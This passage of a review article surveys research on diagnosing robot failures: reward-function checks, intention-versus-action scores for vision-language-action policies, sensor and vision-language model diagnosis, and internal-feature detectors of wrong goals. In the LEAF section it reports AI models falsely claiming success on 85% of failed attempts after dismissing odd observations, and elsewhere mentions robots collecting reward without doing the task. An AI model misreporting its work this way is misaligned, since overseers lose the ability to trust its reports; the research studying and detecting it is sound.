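A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task, in which eleven practitioners set the weights of eight reward features for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when they had not. Both groups could see how each pair of attempts scored, so the coefficient only summarized comparisons that the second group could already make one by one. With six people in one group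 and five in the other, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work also remained slow, averaging 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without.

The choice of attempts matters as much as the formula. Muslimani and colleagues warn that attempts from a narrow range of situations can hide faults in other situations, and suggest including clearly different kinds of behaviour. Automated versions of the test also depend on which attempts are compared. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) checks whether successful attempts outscore failed ones under a reward written by a language model, which avoids retraining a robot for every draft. *PROF* (2025) ranks draft rewards by how often expert attempts outscore other recorded attempts and versions with added noise. Checks like these would catch the penalty of 1.0 only if the failures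 included a mug left in the sink.

### When the comparison misleads

A demonstration that uses more force than necessary can make a usable reward function look wrong. Suppose 6 newtons would have held the wet mug, but the person squeezed with 12 to be safe. At a penalty of 1.5 per newton, a delivery at 6 newtons scores 10 − 9 = 1, more than leaving the mug in the sink or dropping it. A robot that maximized this reward perfectly would therefore put the mug in the rack. The comparison with the 12-newton attempt still suggests that the reward function is at fault. The function does rank those two attempts wrongly, but better training would be enough to get the mug delivered.

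The reward function and the training can also both be faulty. If the mug needs 12 newtons, the penalty of 1.5 is too high, but the robot isn't maximizing that reward either, since dropping the mug scores −6 and doing nothing scores 0. Improving only the training would produce a robot that leaves the mug in the sink. If an engineer corrected only the penalty, the same poor training might still result in a weak grip.

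A reward function can be wrong without having caused the failure being diagnosed. The policy may have commanded 12 newtons despite the penalty, and a worn gripper may have delivered only 4. The scores would still be −8 and −6. Running the policy in simulation first guards against blaming the reward for this failure, because the simulated gripper would hold the mug, which would suggest a fault in the real gripper. The penalty would still need correcting before anyone used it to train the robot again.

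When nobody can supply a good attempt to compare with, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, use a rough substitute based only on the robot's own results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the robot succeeds less than 20% of the time, their software warns that the robot may be collecting reward without doing the task. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the reward may be too weak to guide learning. They describe the first warning as a rule of thumb rather than proof, and found that it gave false alarms in some tasks.

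For the dropped mug, this substitute would give the same result whatever the penalty. A robot that drops every mug at 4 newtons never succeeds, and it averages −2 with a penalty of 0.5 and −6 with a penalty of 1.5. Both cases would trigger the weak-reward warning, although the reward is sound in the first case and penalizes firm grips far too heavily in the second.

When the scores fit more than one explanation, trying a repair can help if the engineer predicts its effect beforehand. *FARL* (2026) describes an automated system that works this way. For example, a robot may touch an object but rarely move it towards the target. The reward may encourage the robot to approach the object without requiring it to keep hold, in which case a new reward should make it hold the object for longer. Alternatively, the robot's observations may not show clearly enough where the target is, in which case better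 observations should produce more movement towards the target. A longer hold under the new reward would support the first explanation even if the object still never reached the target.

All these comparisons depend on having a reward function to calculate the scores with, and most VLAs don't have one.

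## Measuring intention and action separately in learned policies

Without a reward function to check, researchers infer a VLA's aim from part of its behaviour, such as which object it reaches for, or from text it produces. If the aim seems right but the task still fails, they tend to blame the movement, though this inference is often weaker than it seems.

### Reaching for the right object

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested six learned policies on INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Most tasks ask the robot to put one object on another, such as a carrot on a plate. Each attempt gets three main scores:

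- Intention is correct if the gripper comes within 5 centimetres of the object it should pick up, at any moment.
- The grasp succeeds if the gripper takes hold of that object at any moment.
- The task succeeds if the object ends up where the instruction said.

Four of the tasks come from an existing benchmark, SimplerEnv. The others fall into three categories. Object tasks use things missing from the robot's training data, such as a Coke can or a keyboard, or combine familiar things in new ways, such as a carrot on a sponge. Language tasks change the verb, mention objects the robot should leave alone, or describe an object by its appearance, such as "a purple object" for an eggplant. The remaining tasks add irrelevant objects to the scene, describe an object through common knowledge, or do both. Each policy attempted each task 72 times.

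Two of the policies are versions of π0. Fang and colleagues made one by fine-tuning the released model on BridgeV2, a large set of robot demonstrations. They trained the other on BridgeV2 alone, starting from PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0. Octo, which comes in two sizes, is an older policy that does not contain a full vision-language model. The table gives averages over the whole suite.

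| Policy | Intention correct | Grasp succeeded | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained on BridgeV2 alone | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Octo Small | 31.5% | 13.9% | 1.6% |

Fang and colleagues report that most of the VLAs had correct intentions in 80 to 100% of attempts across all categories. They call the difference between this rate and the success rate the intention-action gap. On the four original tasks, the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object 99% of the time but succeeded only 48% of the time. With unfamiliar destinations, it approached the right object 100% of the time and succeeded 24% of the time. There were large exceptions to the high intention scores. SpatialVLA's score fell to 17.7% when both objects were unfamiliar,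 and no policy's intention score exceeded 56% on tasks that combined common-knowledge descriptions with irrelevant objects.

Some of the gap looks like ordinary grasping difficulty. When the destination was a plate, the fine-tuned π0 approached both the carrot and the Coke can in every attempt, but it grasped the can 90% of the time and the carrot only 61%. The carrot appears in BridgeV2 and the can does not, so the object's shape probably mattered more than its familiarity.

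The intention score is a lenient test in most of these scenes because they contain only the object to pick up and its destination. A policy that always approaches whatever it can pick up would pass, regardless of how it interpreted the instruction. The score can also be too strict. If a badly calibrated camera shifts everything by ten centimetres, a robot may aim for the right object but never come within five centimetres of it.

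The score also doesn't measure anything that happens after the grasp. When the fine-tuned π0 had to put an eggplant on a keyboard, it approached the eggplant every time and grasped it in 90% of attempts, but succeeded in only 28%. When the task was to put it in a basket, π0 grasped the eggplant in 97% of attempts and succeeded in 82%. The scores can't distinguish between possible causes of the keyboard failures, such as the eggplant rolling off the keys, the robot letting go too early, or the robot carrying the eggplant elsewhere because it did not connect the word "keyboard" with the object.

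### Where the gap narrows

In five of the six tasks with added objects and a plain instruction, the clutter hardly affected which object the fine-tuned π0 approached. It approached the right one at least 97% of the time. In the sixth task, the robot had to pick up orange juice with an orange nearby. Its intention score dropped from 87.5% to 1.4%, it moved a wrong object in 78% of attempts, and it never succeeded. The gap between the intention score and the success rate almost vanished because both were close to zero.

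An average over the category hides this, since 82.9% looks like a mild general weakness rather than one complete failure. The same thing happened with instructions that mention objects to leave alone. The fine-tuned π0 scored 3% on the orange juice version and between 85% and 100% on the other three. The shared word "orange" is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the whole one, because intention stayed low, at 21% and 7%, in two versions that described the juice indirectly.

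When the instruction called the carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable, the fine-tuned π0 still approached it in 87.5% of attempts. Adding a toy rabbit to the scene caused similar trouble, reducing this to 33%, and the robot moved a wrong object in 51% of attempts. PaliGemma gave the right answer when Fang and colleagues asked it about the same scene, which suggests that training on robot actions had damaged an ability the underlying model had. The intention score is most useful in cases like these, where the scene contains a wrong object and the robot reaches for it.

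A smaller gap between intention and success is not evidence of better execution, because rewording an instruction can narrow the gap while making the robot worse. With unfamiliar verbs, SpatialVLA's intention score fell from 100% to 52%, but its success rate fell only from 40% to 29%, so the gap shrank from about 60 points to 23. Success fell less because SpatialVLA almost stopped approaching the carrot and the spoon, with which it had rarely succeeded before, but did as well as ever with the eggplant.

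The opposite pattern, in which intention stays high but success falls, matters more for diagnosis. Fang and colleagues trained another copy of π0 on paraphrased instructions. When instructions used new verbs, its intention score was 98.6%, but its success rate still fell from 57% to 45%. The effect was stronger in the original fine-tuned π0 when the instruction described a spoon by its appearance. The model approached the spoon in 92% of attempts, down from 96%, but grasped it in 15%, down from 67%.

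The spoon and the gripper were the same, so the change in wording caused those missed grasps. Zhang, Qi and Zheng similarly found that a longer instruction made π0 worse at picking up a blue cube. Fang and colleagues suggest that the VLAs' main limitation is low-level control rather than linking words to objects. They also describe a fragile connection between understanding and movement in these networks, which better explains the spoon result. A high intention score with a low grasp rate therefore doesn't prove that the arm is at fault.

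Newer policies have narrowed the gap on the four original tasks. *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) reports that a VLA called GR00T-N1.7 had an average success rate of 64.3%, which rose to 84.7% after it was trained to represent the purpose of each movement as well as the movement itself. An intention score cannot exceed 100%, so the remaining gap is at most about 15 points. Success with the eggplant and the basket rose from 36% to 96% without any change to the simulated arm. A different extra training signal that did not describe the purpose raised it to 61%, so learning the purpose was probably not the only thing that helped.

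### Naming an obstacle and avoiding it

A model's text offers another way to infer what it has understood. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study navigation with seven general-purpose vision-language models. On 1,931 test routes, each model wrote directions for pedestrians and predicted movements for a drone and a four-legged robot. Hu and colleagues then cross-tabulated naming and action results for every route. Naming is correct if the text names the right kind of obstacle, such as a traffic cone. The action succeeds if the predicted movements reach the goal without coming too close to the obstacle.

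The table's first four columns of figures are shares of all routes. The last two are calculated from those four and show the success rates after a right name and after a wrong one.

| Model | Right name, success | Right name, failure | Wrong name, success | Wrong name, failure | Success after right name | Success after wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 23.3% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 17% | 12% |
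| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 12.8% | 39.7% | 30.1% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 16.4% | 33.2% | 21.4% | 64% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5% | 12.3% | 37.6% | 23.6% | 68% | 61% |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 34.2% | 59% | 54% |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8% | 9.7% | 24.1% | 61.4% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 58.7% | 21% | 26% |

When a model names an obstacle correctly and then fails, the error may not lie in its action alone. The model may identify a cone but misjudge where it stands, or fail to account for which kind of robot it is steering. Hu and colleagues caution against treating such cases as pure action errors, although the caption of their original table calls them "pure planning failure". They therefore treat the four combinations as outcomes rather than causes.

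Their own data show how mixed that group can be. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the largest share of right names followed by failure. In 97% of its failed drone flights, it avoided the obstacle but did not reach the goal. It turned by about 20 degrees at every step, so it was wandering, even though the outcome looks like excessive caution. Llama-3.2-11B also failed mostly without hitting anything, but it flew nearly straight and stopped too soon, covering on average 59% of the route's length.

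Success after a wrong name is even more common. On 40.4% of the routes, Idefics3-8B misnamed the obstacle but still succeeded, and Hu and colleagues say that such successes cannot be credited to reasoning about the obstacle. A model can steer well without knowing whether it is passing a cone or a fence, because the prompt for the movements already gives the positions of the obstacle and the goal, and the side on which to pass. In addition, the obstacle did not affect the drone at its flying height on 71% of the routes.

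This is also why the last two columns are so close. For every model, the success rate after a right name is within about seven points of the rate after a wrong one, and for Llama-3.2-11B the rate is lower after a right name. The name a model gives the obstacle is therefore almost useless for predicting whether the flight succeeded, and a poor basis for explaining why one failed. The naming score also seems to depend on how it is calculated. An appendix gives 61 to 75% for matching the kind of obstacle, while no model in the table exceeds 46%.

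A robot's written plan can be poor evidence of its intention, because the plan may have little effect on its movements. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, tested this on a system they adapted from π0.5, a successor to π0. One network writes a series of target positions for the arm, and another turns them into movements. The researchers erased the targets by replacing each with the arm's current position. This changed the movements only 0.6% as much as rerunning the network with different random noise did, and the success rate stayed at 91%.

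Changing the instruction or the camera image had a large effect, so the second network relied on those inputs to set its aim and made little use of the plan. Reading the first network's plan would therefore have revealed little about what caused the arm's movement. After Xie and colleagues redesigned the link between the two networks, erasing the targets lowered success by 7.4 percentage points, so the plan had become somewhat better evidence of the robot's aim. The same intervention would be a sensible check on any robot before someone uses its written plans for diagnosis.

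### Sorting failures into meaning and movement

Researchers can also watch failed attempts and judge whether the robot misunderstood something or moved badly. Yu and Qiu (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, using a cheap, imprecise arm. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy made 20 attempts at each task.

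Yu and Qiu count a failure as semantic if it involves a state mismatch, where the robot carries on as though the scene were different from what it is. Their execution rate is the average of the rate of unstable grasps and the rate of repeating a movement without making progress. They leave out small alignment errors. The execution figures below follow from their counts.

| Policy | Task success | Failed attempts, out of 80 | Semantic failures | Execution failures |
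|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 33.8% | 53 | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 54 | 70.4% | 93.5% |
| Wall-X | 51.3% | 39 | 61.5% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 56.3% | 35 | 45.7% | 91.4% |

Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution is the main source of failure. But the two rates add up to far more than 100%, so most failures must have received both kinds of label, even though Yu and Qiu describe giving each failure a single main cause. In the packing task, every failed attempt by every policy counts as an unstable grasp, a repeated movement and a state mismatch, so the labels don't distinguish one kind of failure from another.

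The definition of a state mismatch adds to the problem. Yu and Qiu's example is a robot that goes on to transport an object it has failed to grasp. By the earliest-causal-error rule, that failure begins with the grasp, and the robot's later error is not noticing that it missed. The semantic category also includes misread scenes and misunderstood tasks, so it mixes perception and language errors from the five kinds of cause with a failure to recover. The drop from 98% for ACT to 46% for π0.5 may well reflect a real improvement in keeping track of the scene, but it does not show how often either policy had the wrong goal.

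*I-FailSense* separates control errors from semantic misalignments more cleanly. In a control error, the robot fails to carry out a meaningful action, for instance because it drops the object. In a semantic misalignment, it carries out a meaningful action that does not match the instruction, such as turning a pink block right instead of left. To train a detector for misalignments, the researchers paired half of a set of recorded successful demonstrations with a different instruction of the same type. No robot had made an error in these examples, as with the relabelled videos of Pacaud and colleagues.

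The detector judged 91% of simulated test examples correctly. It also recognized 89% of the failures in another simulated set. About 85% of the failures in that set were control errors, which the detector had never trained on. The set contained no successful attempts, so the 89% figure doesn't measure false alarms. After additional training, the detector's accuracy on recordings of real robots was 74%.

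The detector does well on control errors because it learned to check whether the robot did what the instruction says, as the paper also explains. A robot that drops the block and a robot that turns it the wrong way both fail that check. The detector outputs only "success" or "fail", so it does not identify which kind of error occurred.

### From the right object to the right objective

The sink-clearing robot moves faultlessly but has the wrong objective. It reaches for the mug and grasps it in every attempt, but never puts one in the rack. Under the rules of INT-ACT, its intention score would be 100% because it always reaches for the mug, and the gap between intention and action would be as wide as possible. That gap would wrongly suggest that the robot knows what to do but moves badly.

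A robot with the right objective and a weak grip would also reach for the mug, so reaching for it doesn't distinguish the two robots. If other objects were within reach, reaching for the mug is evidence that the robot wasn't targeting a different object and hadn't misread the word "mug". "Approached the correct object" would be a more accurate name for the score than "correct intention".

An objective also covers where the mug should go, how the robot should carry it and when the job is done. The destination is fairly easy to measure as well. A tester could put a rack, a drying mat and a tray on the counter, move them between attempts, and record which one the gripper approaches after a successful grasp. This would expose a robot that always carries mugs to the left. The test might still miss the sink-clearing robot, which heads for the rack until it opens its gripper over the counter, so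 the tester would also have to record whether the policy commanded the release.

How gently the robot handles the mug is harder to score. The fast arm that slings mugs into the rack would pass every INT-ACT measure even if it chipped them. Someone would have to decide how much speed and force the owner accepts, and then measure both. Task success can also mislead in other ways. Yu and Qiu gave up ranking tasks by how much understanding they seemed to require, because in early experiments robots could sometimes solve them through learned associations between camera images and movements.

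Changing only the instruction is a useful test of such links. A tester could put an orange and a carton of orange juice on the table, then ask for the juice in some attempts and the orange in others. If the policy picks up the orange every time, the instruction is not determining its choice, and its correct attempts are no evidence that it understood the instruction.

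## What sensors, internal signals and AI models reveal about the cause

A diagnosis can go wrong because the data don't contain the cause, or because whoever reads the data misses it. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* separates these problems by measuring how much each sensor records about a failure, then testing whether AI models can find the cause in the same recordings.

### What force data and images contain

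The researchers caused the failures themselves, so they knew the true cause of each one. In a simulation, a robot arm picks up a named object and carries it to a goal. It follows a fixed program that succeeds at least 95% of the time when nothing interferes. They then introduced one fault per attempt and collected 2,200 failures of each of three kinds:

- Grasp failures: the object leaves the gripper during the lift because the grip is too weak, the object is too heavy or its surface is too slippery.
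- Detection failures: the robot can't find the object because something hides it, it is absent, the light is dim or the instruction uses a name the robot doesn't know.
- Placement failures: the container is closed, too full or out of reach.

Next, they trained small classifiers to name the cause from one kind of data at a time. If a classifier is right 91% of the time, the data contains enough information to identify the cause at least that often. A better classifier might be right more often.

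A classifier can also score well by using patterns unrelated to the failure, so the researchers accepted a score only after three checks. In the shuffle check, they scrambled the cause labels and trained the classifier again. Accuracy should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something in the data reveals the label. In the transfer check, they tested the classifier on camera angles and scene appearances missing from its training data, and rejected the score if its margin over chance fell by more than a quarter. In the separation check, they kept all attempts from the same simulation run in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognizing near-copies.

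| Failures | Data | Accuracy | Always guessing the most common cause | Accuracy from new camera angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Force and gripper data | 98.6% | 34.7% | Does not apply |
| Grasp | Images, best classifier | 54.5% | 34.7% | 50.6% |
| Detection | Images | 91.0% | 31.5% | 81.3% |
| Placement | Images | 99.8% | 39.7% | 60.5% |

A classifier given force data, which include the forces at the wrist and the opening of the fingers, identifies the cause of a grasp failure almost every time. It was still right in 95% of cases when trained only on mild faults and tested on severe ones, or the reverse. With images, accuracy levelled off at about 54.5% over five increasingly capable classifiers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the images contain little more information about the cause.

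The placement score shows why the checks matter. One injected fault moves the container, so the classifier had learned to use the container's position in the image. That mostly stopped working when the camera angle changed.

Part of the contrast between grasp and detection failures follows from how the researchers built the faults. The simulator never draws grip force, weight or friction, whereas hiding an object or dimming the room necessarily changes the image, so images were bound to reveal more about detection failures. The design did not guarantee that force data would reveal much about grasp failures, but they did. On a real robot, a camera might also pick up cues that the simulator leaves out, such as an arm sagging under a heavy object.

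The position of a sensor matters as well as its type. In the simulated task with a key and a door, Bonin and colleagues measured how well different sensors detect that the key tool has slipped out of its socket. They used the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks an attempt with the fault above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Torque at the wrist of the hand holding the tool gave 0.972, while the force sensor on the robot's other hand gave 0.519. The front camera gave 0.768, and three cameras together gave 0.902.

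A badly placed sensor can also lead to the wrong repair. If one hand turns the key too late, the sensors on the pushing hand give the same readings as they would if the push were too weak. A repair based on those sensors alone would make the robot push harder.

### Six models and the same failures

In the second part of the study, the researchers gave six open vision-language models eight images from each failed attempt and a list of possible causes, including an option to say that the cause could not be determined. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters.

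At first, three models declined to diagnose almost every failure and three almost always named a cause. This difference had more to do with the order of the answer options than with caution. The researchers varied the position of the refusal option for six combinations of model and failure type. In three of these, moving it from the end of the list to the beginning cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. With the refusal option first, Qwen2.5-VL picked whichever option was second in 33 of 35 grasp failures.

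The best model identified the cause of grasp failures from images 34% of the time, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right 40% of the time. For detection failures, where images do contain the cause, always guessing the most common one would have been right 31% of the time, and no model beat that when allowed to decline to answer.

When the researchers removed the option to decline, Pixtral-12B correctly diagnosed 42% of detection failures from images alone, and Cosmos3-Nano 39%. Both results beat this kind of guess, although the researchers say image-only accuracy never did in any version of the test. The difference could be luck, since the models got 15 and 14 of 36 attempts right, compared with 11 from guessing. Both were far below the small classifier's 91%.

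The mistakes would often have led to the wrong repair. The researchers also asked Pixtral-12B and Cosmos3-Nano to explain detection failures in their own words. Pixtral was right in 8% of cases and Cosmos3-Nano in 0%. When another object hid most of the target, Pixtral attributed the failure to the gripper's position. Neither model mentioned dim lighting. The models could infer the cause from the relevant fact about the scene, but failed to get that fact from the images. When the researchers supplied it in one sentence, Pixtral picked the correct cause in 90% of cases and Cosmos3-Nano in 100%.

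Force data helped some of the models. The researchers summarized the force and gripper readings from each grasp failure in ten lines of text, including the peak forces and the moment the object began to slip. From this text alone, four of the six models beat the 40% score from guessing: Llama-3.2 with 54%, InternVL3 with 51%, Pixtral with 49% and Cosmos3-Nano with 46%. These four models got 16 to 19 of the 35 attempts right, compared with 14 from guessing and 11 or 12 from images.

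The gain was modest, and none of the models came near the 98.6% that the small classifier reached with the full data. Qwen improved only when it also had the images, whereas Llama's gain disappeared when images were added. Cosmos-Reason2 did not improve in either case. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) similarly turns a robot's own state signals into text for a vision-language model to read alongside the video.

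The models' stated confidence was useless for judging their diagnoses. Qwen gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. The researchers therefore recommend using the model's measured accuracy and the costs of repair, rather than its stated confidence, to decide whether a robot should ask a person for help.

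Training a model on robot failures does not reliably help either. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested models on 2,197 robot attempts, most of them real. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the models they were fine-tuned from, and worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. The models only had to notice that an attempt had failed, which is easier than finding out why.

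### Telling an agent what went wrong

The largest general-purpose models can now control a robot arm themselves by looking at camera images and sending movement commands. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models learn from their own failures. It distinguishes *slips*, such as a missed grasp, which repeating the action can fix, from *traps*, in which the chosen approach can't work. In one task, a lock opens only if the key turns counterclockwise. Turning it clockwise, which Reason would call a mistake, stalls every time, however carefully the arm moves.

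LEAF consists of 40 simulated tasks, each with at least one trap that is hard to see. The researchers checked that a program with information about the trap could complete the task and that a standard program without it failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%. Within three attempts, their success rates rose to 86.7% and 82.5%.

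To find out what limited the models, the researchers returned to first attempts that had failed because of a hidden shape or physical property. They gave a fresh copy of the same model the record of the failed attempt, one of four levels of feedback, and one retry. Each level of feedback included everything in the levels before it. The researchers ran each retry twice, using 14 failed attempts for GPT-6 Astra, 15 for Opus 5.5 and 18 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows how often the retries succeeded.

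| Feedback | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 28.6% | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Also the measured error, such as the distance from the target | 50.0% | 53.3% | 25.0% |
| Also the hidden cause | 71.4% | 93.3% | 61.1% |
| Also a repair that works | 85.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% |

This ladder separates failure to diagnose from failure to execute. If a model fails until it is given the cause, then succeeds, it could already carry out the repair and lacked only the diagnosis. Opus 5.5 fit this pattern in most cases. If a model still fails when given both the cause and a working repair, the problem is execution. Sonnet 5.5 failed about 40% of the time even then. Its first grasp also held the object in only 30% of cases, compared with 68% for Opus.

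The separation is not perfect, because naming a cause often suggests the repair. In one task, a nearly invisible lid covers a box, and the third level of feedback explains that a cube released over the box stops on the lid. This probably suggests removing the lid, so the feedback also helps with planning. Opus did slightly worse when it was also given the repair. The researchers think it followed the prescribed movements too rigidly, but the difference was only three retries out of 30.

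When GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 missed the cause, they blamed small execution errors in 51% of attempts and adjusted the speed, force or distance of the movement. In another 33%, they treated the unexpected result as a normal part of the scene. In one task, a card with a weight hidden in one end tips off a shelf if that end comes out first. After failing this way, the two models slid the same end out again in 10 of 11 retries.

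The box with the lid shows how such a misdiagnosis happens. Opus commanded the gripper down to 4.5 centimetres, but the gripper stopped at 6.1. Opus treated this as a movement error, concluding that the cube had grazed the wall of the box. It shifted the cube slightly and tried again. The gripper stopped at the same height, and Opus released the cube, leaving it on the lid. Another copy of Opus, which knew about the lid, first lowered the empty gripper until it touched something. It then pushed the lid off and put the cubes in the box.

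In this task and another with transparent parts, the models reported success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false reports by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model's recorded reasoning included something odd and a reason to dismiss it. Only 14% of false reports followed another look at the scene after the last release. Instructing Opus to check every condition of the goal raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when the cause was available to it. A robot's report of success is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

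Instructions on how to work helped more over several attempts. The researchers told another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck finished steps and change at least one decisive choice after each failure. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%.

### Reading features inside a policy

A model's internal activity can contain a diagnosis that its answers don't reflect. Bonin and colleagues asked a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, which hand was late to turn the key or push the door. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity identified the late hand with an AUC of at least 0.98. The model's answers ranged from worse than chance to almost perfect, depending on how the researchers worded the question.

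Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, look for the cause inside the policy that controls the robot. Their method, MIND, starts from the long list of numbers x that one layer of the network produces at each step. Each number mixes many kinds of information, so a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, rebuilds x from separate features:

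x̂ = b + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, αᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. The few features active at any moment often track one thing each, such as the gripper being about to close.

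MIND names features from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the name must also hold in recordings that weren't used to choose it.

To check whether the policy uses these features, the researchers set one at a time to a high value while the simulated robot was running. In OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. So even when a feature's name correctly predicts what the robot will do, changing the feature may have a different effect.

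MIND compares the features' activity with that in successful attempts. When the activity departs from the usual pattern, MIND raises an alarm and reports which concepts contributed most. For example, if a gripper closes just short of a bowl, the policy's estimate of the bowl's position may be wrong, or the policy may have closed the gripper too early. If the feature for closing is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, MIND reports an early decision to close.

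That conclusion rests on weak evidence, the inactivity of one feature. A feature can be named after a concept even if it is active in only 5% of the cases where the concept is true, so the policy may have represented the bowl as near without activating that feature. Even a correct report would not explain why the policy closed the gripper early.

MIND detects failures better than it explains them. For π0.5 in simulation, its alarm had an AUC of 0.991 and raised half as many false alarms as one that used all the internal activity, which had an AUC of 0.988. On a real robot, the main version had AUCs of only 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, which may be no better than chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little of each failure.

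Its descriptions gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about a third of the π0.5 failures in simulation, and 3 of 8 failures in a real task with a pot and a lid. In that task, it mainly confused a lid that the hand never grasped with one that the hand grasped but didn't put in place. A simple rule applied to the same features did about as well as the language model that wrote the descriptions, which suggests that the list of concepts was too limited.

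Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, also used sparse features to predict OpenVLA's failures. Their AUC was 0.81 overall and 0.71 while the robot could still recover. One feature was active when the gripper hovered beside a pot's handle without moving the pot. This is a useful warning, but it describes the robot's behaviour without identifying the objective behind it.

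### Looking for a wrong objective

None of the three main studies tested whether its method could reveal a wrong objective. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* excludes misspecified instructions, every LEAF task states its goal correctly, and MIND's concepts describe positions, contacts and the next movement.

Some of their signals could still help rule out other causes. In the sink-clearing robot, force and gripper data would show the fingers opening on command without any slipping, which would rule out a grip failure. But a planner that marked the carrying step complete too early would produce the same data. MIND might correctly report that the gripper was about to open, or it might raise no alarm if the attempts it had learned to classify as successes were ones that emptied the sink.

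LEAF's feedback can indirectly test whether a robot failed because it had the wrong objective, provided the robot can use the feedback. After Opus received feedback about the lid, it removed the lid and put the cubes in the box, so its earlier failure was not due to a different objective. If a model still fails after receiving feedback about the physical cause, it may be bad at the repair or may have a different objective.

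A more direct approach is to look for the goal in the network's internal activity, but the right goal can be present there without controlling the robot. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed four policies in familiar scenes and asked for an object other than the usual one. In simulation, the policies still went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and two of them did so in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials on real robots. Yet simple classifiers could identify the requested object from the policies' internal activity. An engineer who found the requested object encoded there might wrongly conclude that the robot had aimed for it and missed.

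In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) trained a classifier to predict from OpenVLA's internal activity which of ten tasks in the same simulated scene the robot would complete. They then told the robot not to do one of the tasks, such as putting the bowl on the stove. It did the forbidden task in 79% of 120 trials, about as often as it completed a task on request.

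Two ordinary failure detectors flagged only 7% and 21% of these trials, because the robot performed the forbidden task competently. The goal classifier flagged all of them, but it also flagged all 25 trials where the robot completed no task. It was responding to the task named in the instruction, and searching the instruction for the word "not" would have worked just as well.

The classifier was more useful when the researchers changed the instruction partway through an attempt. They calculated a score that compares the likeliest goal outside the new instruction with the likeliest goal that the instruction allows:

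s = max log p(k) for goals k that are not allowed − max log p(k) for goals k that are allowed

A high score suggests that the robot is pursuing the wrong goal. Among trials with the same change of task, the score had an AUC of 0.88 for identifying those in which the robot ignored the new instruction, compared with 0.74 for a classifier trained to predict success. On 17 trials in which the robot completed a wrong task, the AUCs were 0.96 for the score and 0.75 for the classifier.

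This is the best evidence here that a signal can show when a robot is competently pursuing the wrong goal, although it comes from one model in one simulated scene. Detecting the wrong goal may not require looking inside the network, since a classifier that used only the camera image and the words of the instruction reached 0.87.

The method also needs a list of possible goals, with examples of each, and a record of which are allowed. It could catch the sink-clearing robot only if someone had already thought of "empty the sink" as a possible goal. Anyone who suspected that goal could test for it more simply by putting the mug on the counter before the attempt starts. A robot that had learned to empty the sink might well leave the mug there, while one with a weak grip would still try to carry it to the rack.

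## Whether people can tell the causes apart, with and without explanations

Most people who see a robot fail can't check its force readings or reward function, so they have to rely on what they saw and perhaps an explanation from the robot. Experiments show that people misjudge many failures from sight alone and that a correct explanation usually helps. It is much less clear whether people can tell a wrong objective from an execution error.

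### Judging by eye

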